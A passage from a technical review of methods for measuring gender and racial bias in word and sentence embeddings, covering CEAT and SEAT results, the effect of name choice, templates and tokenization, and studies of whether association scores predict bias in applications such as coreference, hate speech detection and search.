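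They suggest that GPT-2 scores low because its vectors depend more on context, which dilutes general stereotypes. But this dependence can also lower d by adding spread, as varied templates can in SEAT. GPT-2 also barely passes the flowers and insects control and fails the one on instruments and weapons, so its low gender and race scores are weak evidence of low bias. Anisotropy may contribute to the low scores too. *Understanding the Self-Reflection Mechanisms of LLMs through Biased Attitude Associations* (2026) cites evidence that anisotropy makes cosine similarity unreliable for contextual vectors, and describes alternatives that first isolate the directions carrying a particular meaning.

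The choice of sentences matters even after 10,000 draws. When Guo and Caliskan used the same set of sentences for all four models, BERT's gender and career score dropped from 0.92 to 0.41, and its score for science and the arts rose from −0.07 to 0.17. Guo and Caliskan describe the differences between the two sampling methods as small, which does not fit these figures.

### Changing the token, the layer or the metric

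Husse and Spitz reran CEAT and found it more stable than the other tests they reviewed. The main exception was GPT-2 on tests comparing white men's and Black women's names, where one score went from −0.19 to 0.48. They attribute the reversal to how compound words were handled. They kept "fried-chicken" whole, while Guo and Caliskan had shortened it to "chicken". They call the remaining differences marginal, but GPT-2's gender and career score also fell, from 0.34 to 0.03.

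Language models split rare words into pieces, so a tester has to use the first piece, the last piece or an average. For names that the model splits, this choice can determine whether the test finds any bias. On Husse and Spitz's test of white men's and Black women's names, BERT scored 0.17 with the first piece and 0.89 with the last, while GPT-2 scored 1.17 and 0.00. Husse and Spitz conclude that the choice has no apparent effect. Their scores for gender and career support that, since BERT scored between 0.35 and 0.37 with all three options, but BERT's vocabulary contains every word in that test, so it split none of them.

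Husse and Spitz did not vary the layer, but Mukherjee, Raj and colleagues (2023) did in *Global Voices, Local Biases*, which applied WEAT in 24 languages and compared ten ways of obtaining a word's vector. For Chinese and Japanese, BERT's hidden layers consistently gave positive scores, while its input layer, which gives each word a fixed vector, gave mixed or negative ones. They preferred methods with more varied cosine distances within each word set, and BERT's start token did poorly by that measure. But noise can also produce varied distances, so this criterion does not identify the most accurate method.

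Husse and Spitz compared CEAT with a test based on probabilities. The probability test hides a target word, as in "The ___ is filthy", and uses the probability that BERT assigns to "orchid" in the gap. Across their eight bias tests, the two methods' scores had a correlation of −0.12. CEAT's correlation with SEAT was 0.02 on BERT but 0.86 on ELMo. With only eight tests, a correlation has to reach about 0.7 to be statistically significant. The low values therefore don't prove that the methods are unrelated, but they give little reason to treat the scores as interchangeable.

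### Recent uses of CEAT

Researchers have since used CEAT for several purposes, including to measure debiasing in *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* (2022). In *Automated Bias Assessment in AI-Generated Educational Content Using CEAT Framework*, Peng, Shen and colleagues (2025) applied it to AI-written lessons for training tutors. They had GPT-4o choose the target and attribute words, then compared the scores with those from words chosen by people. The correlation was 0.993, but it was based on only four texts. For one of them, the automatic score was 0.019 and the manual score was 0.043. Their system uses retrieval to help find the words, so the result is not evidence about bias in retrieval itself.

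Arimanda, Mukund and colleagues (2026), in *Invisible Influences*, use the name CEAT for the cosine similarity between sentence embeddings of the target and attribute sets. They studied five chatbots, including GPT-4o and DeepSeek-R1, but took the embeddings from RoBERTa, a model similar to BERT. The scores therefore describe how RoBERTa represents the text, not the chatbots' internal vectors. They criticize association tests because a fixed score misses what happens when a chatbot takes on a persona. DeepSeek-R1, for example, had negative CEAT scores, but its bias varied considerably from one persona to another.

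### A word's vector and a passage's vector

Search and clustering systems compare pooled vectors for passages, while CEAT compares vectors for individual words. Husse and Spitz provide the most direct evidence of how much this matters, because they also ran CEAT with sentence vectors:

| Test | Vector | ELMo | BERT | GPT-2 | OPT | BLOOM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flowers/insects | Word | 1.32 | 0.72 | 0.10 | 0.70 | 0.08 |
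| | Sentence | 0.78 | 0.31 | 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| Gender and career | Word | 1.43 | 0.35 | 0.03 | 0.26 | 0.00 |
| | Sentence | 0.51 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.05 | 0.00 |
| White men's/Black women's names, stereotyped traits | Word | 1.03 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.71 | 0.21 |
| | Sentence | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.00 | 0.02 | 0.06 |

Sentence vectors gave lower scores almost everywhere, including on flowers and insects, so the drop doesn't show that they contain less stereotyping. Most of a Reddit comment is about something other than the test word, and that variation obscures the association. Husse and Spitz recommend word vectors as the closest to the original WEAT. That makes sense for studying a language model, but a search engine ranks documents with the sentence vector.

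A name can also affect a passage's embedding more or less than the name's own vector suggests. Suppose an embedder averages 200 token vectors of length 1, and changing the name in a résumé lowers the similarity between the name's vector and a query by 0.06. After averaging, this contributes a drop of only 0.0003. But if the change also lowers the similarity of each of the other 199 vectors by 0.001, they contribute a drop of about 0.001, more than three times as much. Rescaling the average to length 1 would enlarge both contributions by the same factor. CEAT measures only the vector at the name, so it misses the larger contribution.

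In an embedder that uses the closing token's vector, the name's final-layer vector isn't part of the passage vector, so the name can affect the passage vector only through what the closing token picks up from it in earlier layers. Contrastive training also doesn't directly constrain the cosine between two individual words. Running CEAT on a search embedder would therefore measure a by-product of its training.

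Testing the passage vectors directly avoids this mismatch, because the scores then describe the kind of vector that a search system stores. *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026) applies WEAT to two embedders, Gemma-embedding and Qwen3-embedding. It uses 20 synthetic job postings in assertive, "agentic" language and 20 in cooperative, "communal" language. The agentic postings lay closer to male terms, with effect sizes between 1.01 and 1.45 across job titles and full descriptions.

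## Building comparable word sets: moving one test from words to paragraphs

To test an embedder on passages, a researcher has to turn lists of words into passages. The gender and career test, for example, uses eight male and eight female names, and it works only if the two lists differ in gender and in nothing else that affects their vectors. That is roughly true for single words, but it becomes less true as the text around each word grows.

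### Choosing the words

In *Bad Seeds*, Antoniak and Mimno (2021) collected 178 word sets from 18 widely cited papers on measuring bias. Seven of the papers reused sets from earlier bias research, and some gave no reason for their choice of words.

To test how much the choice of word set matters, Antoniak and Mimno trained one word2vec model on Goodreads reviews of romance novels and another on reviews of history and biography. In each model, they measured how close six published sets of female words lay to a set of unpleasant words. The six sets gave similar results on the romance reviews but widely varying results on the history and biography reviews. A researcher asking which reviewers portray women more negatively could therefore get a different answer by picking a different set. Some variation is unsurprising, since one set has words like "sister" and "daughter" and another has "nanny"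 and "socialite".

They also measured how well an embedding separates two sets of words. They ranked the whole vocabulary along the direction that distinguishes the sets, took the difference between the sets' average ranks, and scaled it from 0 to 1. Career and family words scored 0.933 on a model trained on Wikipedia articles, the highest of the published pairs they list. Lists of Black and white surnames scored 0.050, as one would expect when "Harris" and "Robinson" appear on both. The test's career and family words are therefore fairly well separated, and most of its problems come from the names.

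One of the eight male names is "Bill", a word that can also mean an invoice or a draft law. Zhou, Kaneko and Bollegala (2022) show how much a second meaning can matter in *Sense Embeddings are also Biased*, using models that give each sense of a word its own vector. In one of these models, "black" had a bias score of 4.64 as a race and 1.64 as a colour. When they averaged the word's senses into one vector, the score was 5.36, higher than for either sense. They had to drop the name-based tests because the models had no vectors for personal names, so their method can't separate the name "Bill" from the word's other meanings.

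Names also belong to famous people. Shwartz, Rudinger and Tafjord (2020) found in *You are grounded!* that language models continue "Donald is a" very differently from the same phrase with other names, often with more negative text than average. In a test about careers, "Bill" and "Steve" could bring in associations with Bill Gates and Steve Jobs.

### Rare names and split names

Names used to represent different groups can differ greatly in frequency. *Unmasking the Mask* (2021) lists counts from Wikipedia and a large collection of books, in which "James" occurs 491,860 times and "Jamal" 6,292 times, a ratio of about 78 to one. Language models are also more likely to split rare names into pieces.

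Wolfe and Caliskan (2021), in *Low Frequency Names Exhibit Bias and Overfitting in Contextualizing Language Models*, checked both properties for 3,757 American first names, which they labelled by the race and gender of most people who have them:

| Names mostly held by | Median count in Wikipedia | Share that BERT keeps whole |
|---|---|---|
| White men | 28,455 | 62% |
| Black men | 21,857 | 56% |
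| White women | 5,968 | 31% |
| Black women | 1,566 | 8% |

They then put each name into "This person's name is ___." and measured whether its vector was closer to career or family words. Among women's names in BERT, the rank correlation between frequency and relative closeness to career words was −0.55, so more common names tended to be closer to family words. A tester who picks common women's names will find more gender bias in BERT than one who picks rare ones. The correlation was −0.33 in XLNet, another language model, and close to zero in GPT-2 and T5.

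For race, BERT showed the opposite pattern, with rarer minority names closer to unpleasant words. The correlation between frequency and pleasantness was 0.49 with 25 pleasant and 25 unpleasant words, the result reported in the paper's abstract. With eight words of each kind it was −0.02, so the effect of name frequency depends on the attribute list.

Frequency can also change the spread of the scores. When Wolfe and Caliskan put every name into the same 1,000 Reddit comments, the vectors of rare names varied less from one comment to the next in all four models. They took this as a sign that the models had overfitted to the few contexts in which those names appeared during training. Part of their evidence for overfitting no longer holds. In *Erratum to 2021.emnlp-main.41*, Wolfe (2022) reported a bug in the code that compared each name's vectors across layers, and the correlation with frequency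 disappeared after the correction.

A name's rarity, its splitting into several tokens and the race associated with it tend to go together, so it is hard to tell which of them affects a score. An and Rudinger (2023), in *Nichelle and Nancy*, separated them by swapping first names in tests of social common sense while controlling for the other factors. Both the demographic group and the number of tokens affected the models' behaviour, so splitting matters independently. Rarity can also make a null result impossible to interpret. *Investigating Gender Bias in Turkish Language Models* (2024) found no significant difference in pleasantness between Turkish and Kurdish names, but it was unclear whether the Kurdish names were common enough in the training text for the models to have learned anything about them.

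### From words to template sentences

All sixteen names fit the same eight SEAT templates, so the two sets of names stay matched in wording. The attribute words don't all fit the same templates, because nouns with a plural form fit more of them. If one attribute list has more of these nouns, the test partly compares plural sentences with singular ones, as well as career with family.

Splitting also becomes a bigger problem in a sentence. In an embedder that averages token vectors, the number of pieces determines how much of the average comes from the name:

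| Text | Share of tokens, name in one piece | Share of tokens, name in three pieces |
|---|---|---|
| The name alone | 100% | 100% |
| "This is ___." | 25% | 50% |
| A paragraph with 89 other tokens | 1.1% | 3.3% |

BERT's tokenizer keeps all sixteen names in the gender and career test whole, but it would split many of the names used in tests of race into pieces.

The wording of the template can matter more than either of these. Seshadri, Pezeshkpour and Singh (2022), in *Quantifying Social Biases Using Templates is Unreliable*, rewrote the templates of four published bias tests. They changed the tense, switched between active and passive, or replaced words with synonyms, and kept the rewrites that a group of language-processing researchers approved by majority vote. The model was RoBERTa. The largest changes came in a fill-in-the-blank test, which measures whether the model associates each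 trait more with men or with women:

| Template | Positive traits associated more with men | Negative traits associated more with men |
|---|---|---|
| "___ is ___." (original) | 22% | 21% |
| "___ was ___." | 67% | 71% |
| "___ can be described as ___." | 6% | 3% |

With "is", RoBERTa appears to associate most traits with women. With "was", it appears to associate most of them with men.

Another test had the model judge whether one sentence follows from another. The difference between men and women in the share of neutral answers was −0.114 with the original template and 0.175 with a passive version. In the sentiment test, 13 of 40 rewrites changed the verdict, but this count overstates how unstable the test was. Nine of the 13 went from a significant difference to a non-significant one, which a small shift can cause, and only one reversed the direction.

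Seshadri and colleagues measured predictions, not sentence vectors, so their percentages don't apply to embedding models. *The Tail Wagging the Dog* (2022) tests more models and a wider range of rewrites, and its findings are consistent. SEAT's mismatched results for mathematics and science are a reason to expect similar problems with sentence vectors.

### Shuffling the attribute words

Gray, Milanova and Wu (2024), in *Enhancing Bias Assessment for Complex Term Groups in Language Embedding Models*, tried to make the score depend less on how the tester sorts the words. Their method, SD-WEAT, keeps the names but pools the 16 career and family words. It draws four of these words at random, splits them into two pairs, and computes WEAT's effect size with the pairs as the attribute sets. It repeats this 100 times, and the score is the standard deviation of the effect sizes. If the male and female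 names relate differently to career and family, some draws should give large positive values and others large negative ones, which makes the standard deviation high.

On GloVe, SD-WEAT scores had a correlation of 0.79 with the ordinary WEAT effect sizes across ten tests. For gender and career, the SD-WEAT score was 1.35 and the WEAT effect size was 1.81. Gray and colleagues also trained four kinds of embedding nine times each on samples of Wikipedia, and SD-WEAT varied less between training runs than WEAT did.

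Some of that stability arises because a standard deviation can't be negative, which gives it less room to vary but also means it can't show the direction of a bias. For example, on the mathematics and arts test, BERT had an effect size of −0.63, which goes against the stereotype, but an SD-WEAT score of 0.42. The draws are also imprecise, since only about one in seven compares two career words with two family words.

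Unrelated words also produce varied effect sizes, so zero is not a neutral baseline. Gray and colleagues therefore compared each score with scores from randomly chosen words, and BERT's 0.17 for gender and career was lower than random words typically gave. SD-WEAT doesn't change the names, so it doesn't address the problems with names that are rare, split into several tokens, or famous.

### From sentences to paragraphs

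May and colleagues included a few paragraph-length tests in the supplement to their SEAT paper. One uses a 78-word paragraph about Donna, an assistant vice president at an aircraft company, that describes her duties, her products and her coming performance review. "Donna" occurs once, while "she" and "her" occur four times in total, so most of the words that mark her gender are pronouns. One of the attribute sentences is "The assistant vice president is strong," in which three of the six words repeat the job title. The cosine between the two texts will reflect that overlap and the difference in length as well as any effect of gender.

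A realistic paragraph also has a topic. A description of Donna's sales work will lie close to career words whoever the employee is. If the tester puts every name into the same paragraph, the topic affects both groups of names about equally and mostly cancels out of the gap between them. The effect size d, which is that gap divided by the standard deviation, still depends heavily on how many topics the tester uses. With one paragraph, the standard deviation across the names might be 0.0006, so a gap of 0.001 gives a d of about 1.7. With 20 paragraphs on different topics, the standard deviation might be 0.05, and the same gap gives a d of 0.02.

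Real biographies of men and women would also differ in their subjects' jobs and lives, and the test could not separate those differences from the effect of gender. Repeating one paragraph with sixteen different names avoids this problem, though the text is less natural.

### What happens when only the names change

Manchanda and Shivaswamy (2025), in *What is in a name?*, measured how far a passage's vector moves when only its names change. They made 20 versions of each of a set of film and book plot summaries, all under 250 words. In each version they replaced every character's name with one drawn at random from a long international list, using the same new name for all mentions of a character. In the main experiment they also replaced country names. They embedded the versions with up to 14 embedding models and averaged the cosine similarity over all 190 pairs of versions.

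The table gives the averages for five of the embedders on the book plots. The last three columns use plots that mention no places.

| Embedder | People and countries changed | People changed, any origin | People changed, Spanish names only | People changed, Indian names only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 0.693 | 0.731 | 0.784 | 0.750 |
| msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 | 0.707 | 0.747 | 0.825 | 0.780 |
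| all-mpnet-base-v2 | 0.777 | 0.796 | 0.842 | 0.816 |
| voyage-3-lite | 0.781 | 0.810 | 0.847 | 0.850 |
| Gemini | 0.890 | 0.906 | 0.930 | 0.931 |

Manchanda and Shivaswamy treat any similarity below 1 as bias, which goes too far. Who a story is about is part of its content, and someone searching for a story about Mike doesn't want the one about Dwayne. They do accept that some applications need the names. They also call Gemini the least biased embedder, but models differ in the range of cosines they produce, so a similarity of 0.89 is hard to judge without the similarity between unrelated plots for comparison.

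Comparisons within one embedder are safer. For all-mpnet-base-v2, the shortfall from 1 was 0.204 with names of any origin and 0.158 with Spanish names only. More than three quarters of the shortfall remained when all the names came from one country, so a change of apparent nationality explains only a small part of it.

The experiment doesn't do the same for gender. The lists mix men's and women's names, and the replacement procedure ignores gender but leaves the pronouns in place, so Mike can become Priya and still be "he". Some of the remaining movement may come from such changes. These figures don't show how far a vector moves when one man's name replaces another man's.

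In a second experiment, Manchanda and Shivaswamy tested whether names can affect similarity more than plot does. They wrote ten sets of three passages: a query, a passage with the same meaning but different names, and a passage with the same names but a different meaning. In one set, the query has Alejandro running to a store for a cold drink. Hiroki does the same in the passage with the same meaning, while in the passage with the same name, Alejandro has stopped buying cold drinks. The embedder msmarco-distilbert-cos-v5 gave the same-meaning passage a similarity to the query of 0.58 and the same-name passage 0.69.

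The reported figure is the probability that a matching pair scores higher than a non-matching one, so guessing would give 0.5. Thirteen of the 14 embedders scored between 0.07 and 0.36, and Gemini scored 0.71. The test has only ten sets, and the non-matching passages often repeat the query's wording while the matching ones paraphrase it. But every embedder scored at least 0.92 when all three passages had the same names, so the wording alone was not enough to cause the low scores.

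Manchanda and Shivaswamy address this by having a language model delete the names of people, places and organizations before they embed the text. In the cold drink example, this changed the similarities to 0.80 for the matching passage and 0.47 for the other. Across the ten sets, every embedder then scored at least 0.94. Replacing the names with placeholders such as "CHAR_A" worked slightly less well for most embedders, and the choice of placeholder also affected the vectors.

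The benefit was smaller on a larger task that used human ratings of 1,600 machine-written summaries. Deleting names improved the rank correlation between similarity and the ratings for 13 of the 14 embedders. The correlation rose from 0.245 to 0.327 for all-distilroberta-v1, but only from 0.374 to 0.382 for OpenAI's text-embedding-3-small. It fell from 0.359 to 0.322 for voyage-3-lite.

Deleting names also does not necessarily hide gender. The language model had instructions to keep "he" and "she", so in the paragraph about Donna it would remove only one of the five words that mark her gender.

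### Names as stand-ins for groups

If almost any change of name moves a passage's vector, the difference between the "John" and "Amy" versions of a résumé can't be attributed to gender alone, because changing "John" to "Paul" would also have moved the vector. Some ranking studies account for this by also swapping names within a group. An association test relies on averaging across names, and eight is a small number to average over. If individual names shift the association with a standard deviation of 0.01 for reasons unrelated to gender, the gap between two eight-name averages will vary by about 0.005 by chance. With 50 names per group, it would still vary by about 0.002.

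Group labels such as "man" and "woman" avoid the quirks of individual names, but they don't test the same thing. A résumé nearly always has a name on it but rarely states that the applicant is a woman. Texts that do mention a group are often about that group, so the label becomes associated with their topics. The two kinds of test can also give different results. May and colleagues found bias more often with names, while the Turkish study found more bias with group terms. Antoniak and Mimno cite research in which names and pronouns produced different directions in the embedding, some of which reflected age instead of gender.

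Gender has well-matched labels, but race does not. In the counts from *Unmasking the Mask*, "men" occurs about 1.01 million times and "women" 0.84 million, while "African" occurs 278,533 times and "Caucasian" 7,747. "Black" and "white" are both common, but they are also colours. "African American" is two words, and few people use the parallel term "European American". Writers often mention a person's race only when the person isn't white, so English has no everyday word for white people that appears in the same kinds of sentence as "Black". Many other groups also lack well-matched labels, and a tester who wants single words for them has to accept a mismatch or go back to names.

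### Checks that help, and their limits

Matching the names on frequency and number of tokens removes the most obvious difference between "James" and "Jamal". But it requires counts from the training text, which developers often don't publish, and Wolfe and Caliskan had to work from reconstructions. Matching can also make the test less realistic. If most Black women's names are rare, the white men's names that match them must be rare too, and the test no longer covers the names that an embedder will mostly process. Choosing very common names isn't safe either. *On The Origin of Cultural Biases in Language Models* (2025) reports that models answered questions best about names and other entities of medium frequency (roughly 1,000 to 100,000 occurrences) and did worse on both rarer and more common ones.

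Using several templates shows whether a result depends on the wording. Averaging the results doesn't help much when they disagree as strongly as those for "is" and "was" did for RoBERTa, because the average describes neither sentence. To make the test resemble a search through résumés, the tester needs to insert every name into each of several passages from real résumés, rather than add more short templates.

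Antoniak and Mimno recommend comparing any word set with alternatives. A strict way to do this is to settle the design with one set of names and then compute the score on names held out until the end. If the result holds for the new names, it probably doesn't depend on particular names like "Bill" or "Donna", but it could still come from something the two sets share. If all the women's names were popular in the same decade, for instance, new names from that decade will have the same associations with age.

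Reporting the spread takes almost no extra work. A tester can publish the raw gap for each template and passage, along with each name's own association, so readers can see whether one odd name produces the whole result. But close agreement among the names doesn't prove that the test measures gender. If the embedder splits every woman's name in the list into pieces and keeps every man's name whole, the scores can agree closely and still reflect the splitting.

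## Whether association scores predict application bias: the correlation studies

To find out whether an association test predicts application bias, researchers need models that differ in bias. For each model, they need an intrinsic score, computed from its vectors, and an extrinsic score, measured in an application. Some researchers compared unrelated models, while others made many versions of one model, and the results depend heavily on that choice.

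### Static embeddings with more and less bias

Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues trained their own static embeddings with word2vec and fastText. FastText also learns vectors for short letter sequences, so "childish" shares part of its vector with "child". They then changed the amount of stereotyping in two ways. Dataset balancing lowers the bias by removing some sentences like "She was a talented housekeeper" from the training text, or raises it by removing some like "He was a talented housekeeper". Attract-Repel adjusts the vectors after training. It can push "she" away from "housekeeper" and toward "analyst", or do the reverse.

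Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues then trained applications on each version, keeping the word vectors fixed. One application was coreference resolution, working out whom a word such as "he" refers to. They tested it on WinoBias, a set of sentences about people in different occupations, such as one in which a physician hires a secretary because "he" or "she" is overwhelmed with clients. They measured bias as how much better the system did when the right answer fit the stereotype. The other application was hate speech detection on Twitter, in English and Spanish. For this, they measured the difference in performance between tweets aimed at different groups, such as men and women. They calculated each gap for precision (the share of the system's positive answers that are correct) and recall (the share of true cases it finds).

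For Spanish, they first had to rebuild WEAT's word lists. In an existing translation, nearly all the nouns for both science and the arts were grammatically feminine, and words of the same grammatical gender tend to have similar vectors. They also wrote a new test that compares typical names of migrants and non-migrants.

They present the results mainly as scatterplots, with few exact correlations:

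| Application and bias | word2vec | fastText |
|---|---|---|
| English coreference, gender | Moderate positive correlation with both gaps | No significant correlation |
| English hate speech, gender | None overall | None overall |
| Spanish hate speech, gender | None | Moderate negative correlation with the precision gap |
| Spanish hate speech, migrants | Negative with the precision gap in some conditions | Positive with the recall gap, only after dataset balancing |

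The result for English hate speech combines two opposite trends. A higher WEAT score was associated with a larger recall gap after Attract-Repel but a smaller one after dataset balancing. Two embeddings with the same WEAT score can therefore differ in application bias because of how their developers altered them. Application bias also varied with the type of embedding. Before any alteration, the fastText system's precision was 10 points higher for hate speech aimed at men than at women, while the word2vec system's was 4 points lower.

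Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues expected coreference to show the clearest relationship because WinoBias and WEAT both use words about work. They suggest that fastText is less predictable because changing one word's vector also affects other words that share its letter sequences. They advise researchers to measure bias in applications directly, and they doubt that more complex models would give better correlations.

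### Matching the words to the application

Katô and Miyao (2024), in *Analyzing Correlations Between Intrinsic and Extrinsic Bias Metrics of Static Word Embeddings*, questioned whether the two measures had captured the same bias. One of the WEAT tests compares mathematics with the arts, whereas WinoBias covers occupations such as physician and secretary. An embedding could encode a strong stereotype about school subjects but a weak one about jobs.

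They repeated the English experiments with 45 versions of each embedding and took the association test's words from the application's test data. For WinoBias, the target sets were its stereotypically male and female occupations, and the attribute sets were "he" and "him" versus "she" and "her". For hate speech, they looked for words that were unusually common in hateful tweets, or in tweets about one group, and picked from the top candidates by hand. They also compared tweets that resemble white English with tweets that resemble African American English.

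The table gives the range of rank correlations between the WEAT effect size and the gaps in precision, recall and F1, a score that combines the two:

| Application | Embedding | Words from the test data | Standard WEAT lists |
|---|---|---|---|
| WinoBias | word2vec | 0.83 to 0.91 | −0.16 to 0.11 |
| WinoBias | fastText | 0.88 to 0.91 | −0.22 to −0.08 |
| Hate speech, gender | word2vec | −0.11 to 0.33 | −0.15 to −0.03 |
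| Hate speech, gender | fastText | −0.14 to 0.21 | −0.25 to 0.24 |
| Hate speech, race | word2vec | −0.20 to 0.24 | −0.07 to 0.06 |
| Hate speech, race | fastText | −0.23 to 0.09 | −0.17 to 0.08 |

For coreference, changing the words turned almost no correlation into a very strong one, even for fastText. But when Katô and Miyao switched to the occupation words for measuring bias, they also switched to those words and their neighbours for altering the embeddings. In the matched condition, they directly moved words like "physician" toward or away from "he", and WinoBias tests those same words. In the other condition, they altered the embeddings with words about careers, family, mathematics, science and the arts, so the occupations may have moved much less. The high correlations show that changes to particular word vectors carry through to an application that relies on those words, but not that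 a matched WEAT could rank embeddings whose bias differs for other reasons.

In the earlier study, Goldfarb-Tarrant and colleagues print a formula for WEAT that uses the largest cosine with each attribute set instead of the mean, which may be an error. Katô and Miyao used the mean and also found no correlation with the standard lists, so the possible error doesn't explain the difference between the studies.

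Even with a correlation of 0.9, a WEAT score of zero doesn't mean the application is unbiased. When the matched WEAT score was zero, the coreference system's F1 score was still about 0.1 higher on stereotypical sentences. Some of that gap could come from the system's training text. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* reports that this text has more male than female pronouns and refers to men by profession more often.

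Matching the words helped much less with hate speech. Katô and Miyao predicted that the correlations with the precision and recall gaps would have opposite signs. If an embedding places African American English closer to hateful words, the detector should flag more harmless tweets in that dialect, which lowers precision, but also catch more of the hateful ones, which raises recall. They write that the results don't fit this prediction well, although all eight matched WEAT correlations with precision and recall have the predicted sign. The correlations are weak, and only one of them, 0.33, has a p-value below 0.05.

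They explain the weakness by saying that a hateful word doesn't necessarily make a tweet hateful. WinoBias tests which occupation a system links to a pronoun, which is close to what WEAT measures. Hate speech detection and search both depend on the meaning of a whole text, so the hate speech result is the more relevant of the two for search.

### Comparing unrelated language models

Cao, Pruksachatkun and colleagues (2022), in *On the Intrinsic and Extrinsic Fairness Evaluation Metrics for Contextualized Language Representations*, compared 19 models, including versions of BERT, RoBERTa, GPT-2 and XLNet. One of their intrinsic measures was CEAT, which averages WEAT scores over many real sentences. Their application measures included how often a toxicity or hate speech classifier flags harmless text about a group, and how toxic or negative the text is when a model continues a prompt about the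 group. They fine-tuned the models for classification but not for text generation, and only 12 of the 19 were suitable for generation.

For each measure, they calculated a score for every group and took the variance of those scores as the model's bias. The variance is high when a model treats groups very differently. But it doesn't show which group does worse, so a model could have high variance on both measures because of prejudice against one group on the first measure and a different group on the second.

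CEAT normally uses pleasant and unpleasant words, while most of the application measures concern toxicity. Cao and colleagues therefore ran it again with 20 toxic and 20 non-toxic words from the toxicity classifier's dataset. Each cell shows the correlation with the standard words, then with the toxicity words:

| Application measure | Gender | Race | Religion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity classifier | −0.12, 0.04 | −0.06, 0.08 | 0.28, 0.42 |
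| Hate speech classifier | −0.12, 0.17 | −0.05, 0.49 | 0.23, 0.43 |
| Toxicity of generated text | 0.21, 0.91 | 0.41, 0.41 | 0.19, 0.56 |
| Sentiment of generated text | −0.03, −0.46 | 0.67, −0.18 | −0.42, 0.38 |

Eight of the nine correlations with toxicity measures rose, and the other stayed the same. For gender and race, the correlation with sentiment fell, as expected after the words about pleasantness were replaced. Most of the results are still too weak to rely on. With 12 models, a correlation has to reach about 0.58 to be significant at the 0.05 level, and with 19, about 0.46.

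The matched words came from the toxicity classifier's own dataset, yet for gender, the CEAT scores had a correlation of only 0.04 with bias in that classifier. With the same words, the correlation with bias in generated text was 0.91. One plausible reason is that fine-tuning a model into a classifier changes the vectors that CEAT measured, whereas the generated text comes from the original model. But race and religion don't show such a clear contrast, and the 0.91 is one of a dozen correlations from a small set of models.

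Besides changing the words, they tried other ways to remove mismatches. The correlation between a different pair of stereotype measures rose from −0.18 to 0.08 when they compared only the racial groups that both measures cover, and to 0.02 when they used prompts from the same dataset for both. Some of the prompts about religion already contained toxic or stereotyped content, and filtering these out changed the correlation between CEAT and sentiment from −0.42 to 0.11. The adjustments removed several negative correlations but produced no strong positive ones.

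The application scores can also depend on settings that have nothing to do with the vectors. Cao and colleagues raised GPT-2's sampling temperature, which controls how randomly it chooses words, from 0.5 to 1.0. The share of sentences rated negative rose from 4.6% to 15.6%, though the test used only five prompts.

*Measuring Fairness with Biased Rulers* makes a similar comparison of five models: two sizes of BERT, multilingual BERT, DistilBERT and RoBERTa. The intrinsic measures included SEAT and Tan and Celis's version of it, which uses the vector at the inserted word. One application measure was the gap between women and men in how often a system correctly predicts their professions from their biographies. The strongest correlation with that gap was −0.80, for Tan and Celis's version.

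A higher SEAT score normally means more bias, as does a larger gap in the biography test, so the two should correlate positively. The paper reports a negative correlation and describes it as expected because a larger gap means more bias. Taken literally, the result means that models with stronger gender associations had smaller gaps. The sample is also tiny. With one pair of scores per model, five models would need a correlation of about 0.88 to reach significance.

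The paper attributes some of the disagreement to the templates and the choice of vector. On BERT, scores from different templates agreed better when they were computed from the inserted word's vector than from the start token's. Fine-tuning may also contribute, since its data can add biases that the original model didn't have. The paper recommends measuring bias in the application, alongside intrinsic measures that don't use embeddings directly.

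### One model trained in different ways

When a study compares unrelated models, a weak correlation could have many causes. *How Gender Debiasing Affects Internal Model Representations, and Why It Matters* rules out many of them by starting every main experiment from RoBERTa. The researchers fine-tuned it for two tasks, coreference resolution and predicting professions from biographies, using either the original training data or data altered to reduce gender bias. They measured the vectors after fine-tuning, so the scores describe the model that the application uses.

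Besides CEAT, they used a measure called compression. They trained a small classifier to predict gender from the vectors and recorded how efficiently it learned from growing amounts of data. Higher compression means gender is easier to extract. Unlike CEAT, compression uses texts from the application's own test set and needs no list of career or family words.

The table below shows how strongly each intrinsic measure correlated with application bias. R² is the square of the correlation, so it ranges from 0 to 1 and doesn't show whether the correlation was positive or negative.

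| Application measure | R² for compression | R² for CEAT |
|---|---|---|
| Coreference, difference in F1 | 0.82 | 0.25 |
| Coreference, total gap in recall | 0.82 | 0.30 |
| Professions, total gap in recall | 0.05 | 0.02 |
| Professions, total gap in false positives | 0.35 | 0.08 |

An R² of 0.25 corresponds to a correlation of about 0.5, so CEAT was somewhat predictive of bias in coreference, but it was barely predictive for professions. Compression predicted coreference bias very well but was also weak on professions.

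To find out why, the researchers kept each fine-tuned language model fixed and retrained only the final layer on the original data. This layer turns the vectors into a choice of profession. The last two columns show how closely the gap between women's and men's recall followed the share of women in each profession. A value of 1 would mean the gap followed the share exactly.

| Training data for professions | Compression | CEAT | Bias before retraining | Bias after retraining |
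|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 4.12 | 0.22 | 0.76 | 0.78 |
| Extra copies added to balance gender | 8.52 | 0.29 | 0.73 | 0.81 |
| Examples removed to balance gender | 3.57 | 0.22 | 0.32 | 0.70 |
| Names and gendered words removed | 1.70 | 0.23 | 0.70 | 0.71 |

Removing training examples cut the bias by more than half, but most of it returned when the final layer was retrained on the original data. The vectors still contained the gender information, but the final layer had stopped using it. In another experiment, the researchers left RoBERTa's vectors unchanged and trained only the final layer on balanced data, which still lowered the application's bias. No measure of the vectors alone could have detected that improvement, because the vectors were identical.

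This explains some of the disagreement in the other studies, but it isn't an obstacle to prediction in simple vector search, which has no trained layer after the vectors. Even after retraining, CEAT's R² for professions stayed below 0.06, while compression's R² rose on most measures, in one case from 0.20 to 0.57. The paper suggests that CEAT predicted poorly because its words and sentences came from outside the application and because a name such as "Sarah" carries information about class and culture as well as gender.

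### Measuring a shift from a reference model

The strongest recent evidence that a measure of vectors can track behaviour comes from Jeliński, Dubiński and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Bias Detection in LLMs via Relative Representations of Hidden States*. They ask how much fine-tuning has changed a model's associations with a group, compared with the original model. Their method uses 1,000 neutral anchor sentences, such as "Women use technology in their daily routines." It describes every other sentence x by its cosine similarities to the anchors:

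r(x) = [cos(x, anchor 1), cos(x, anchor 2), …, cos(x, anchor 1,000)]

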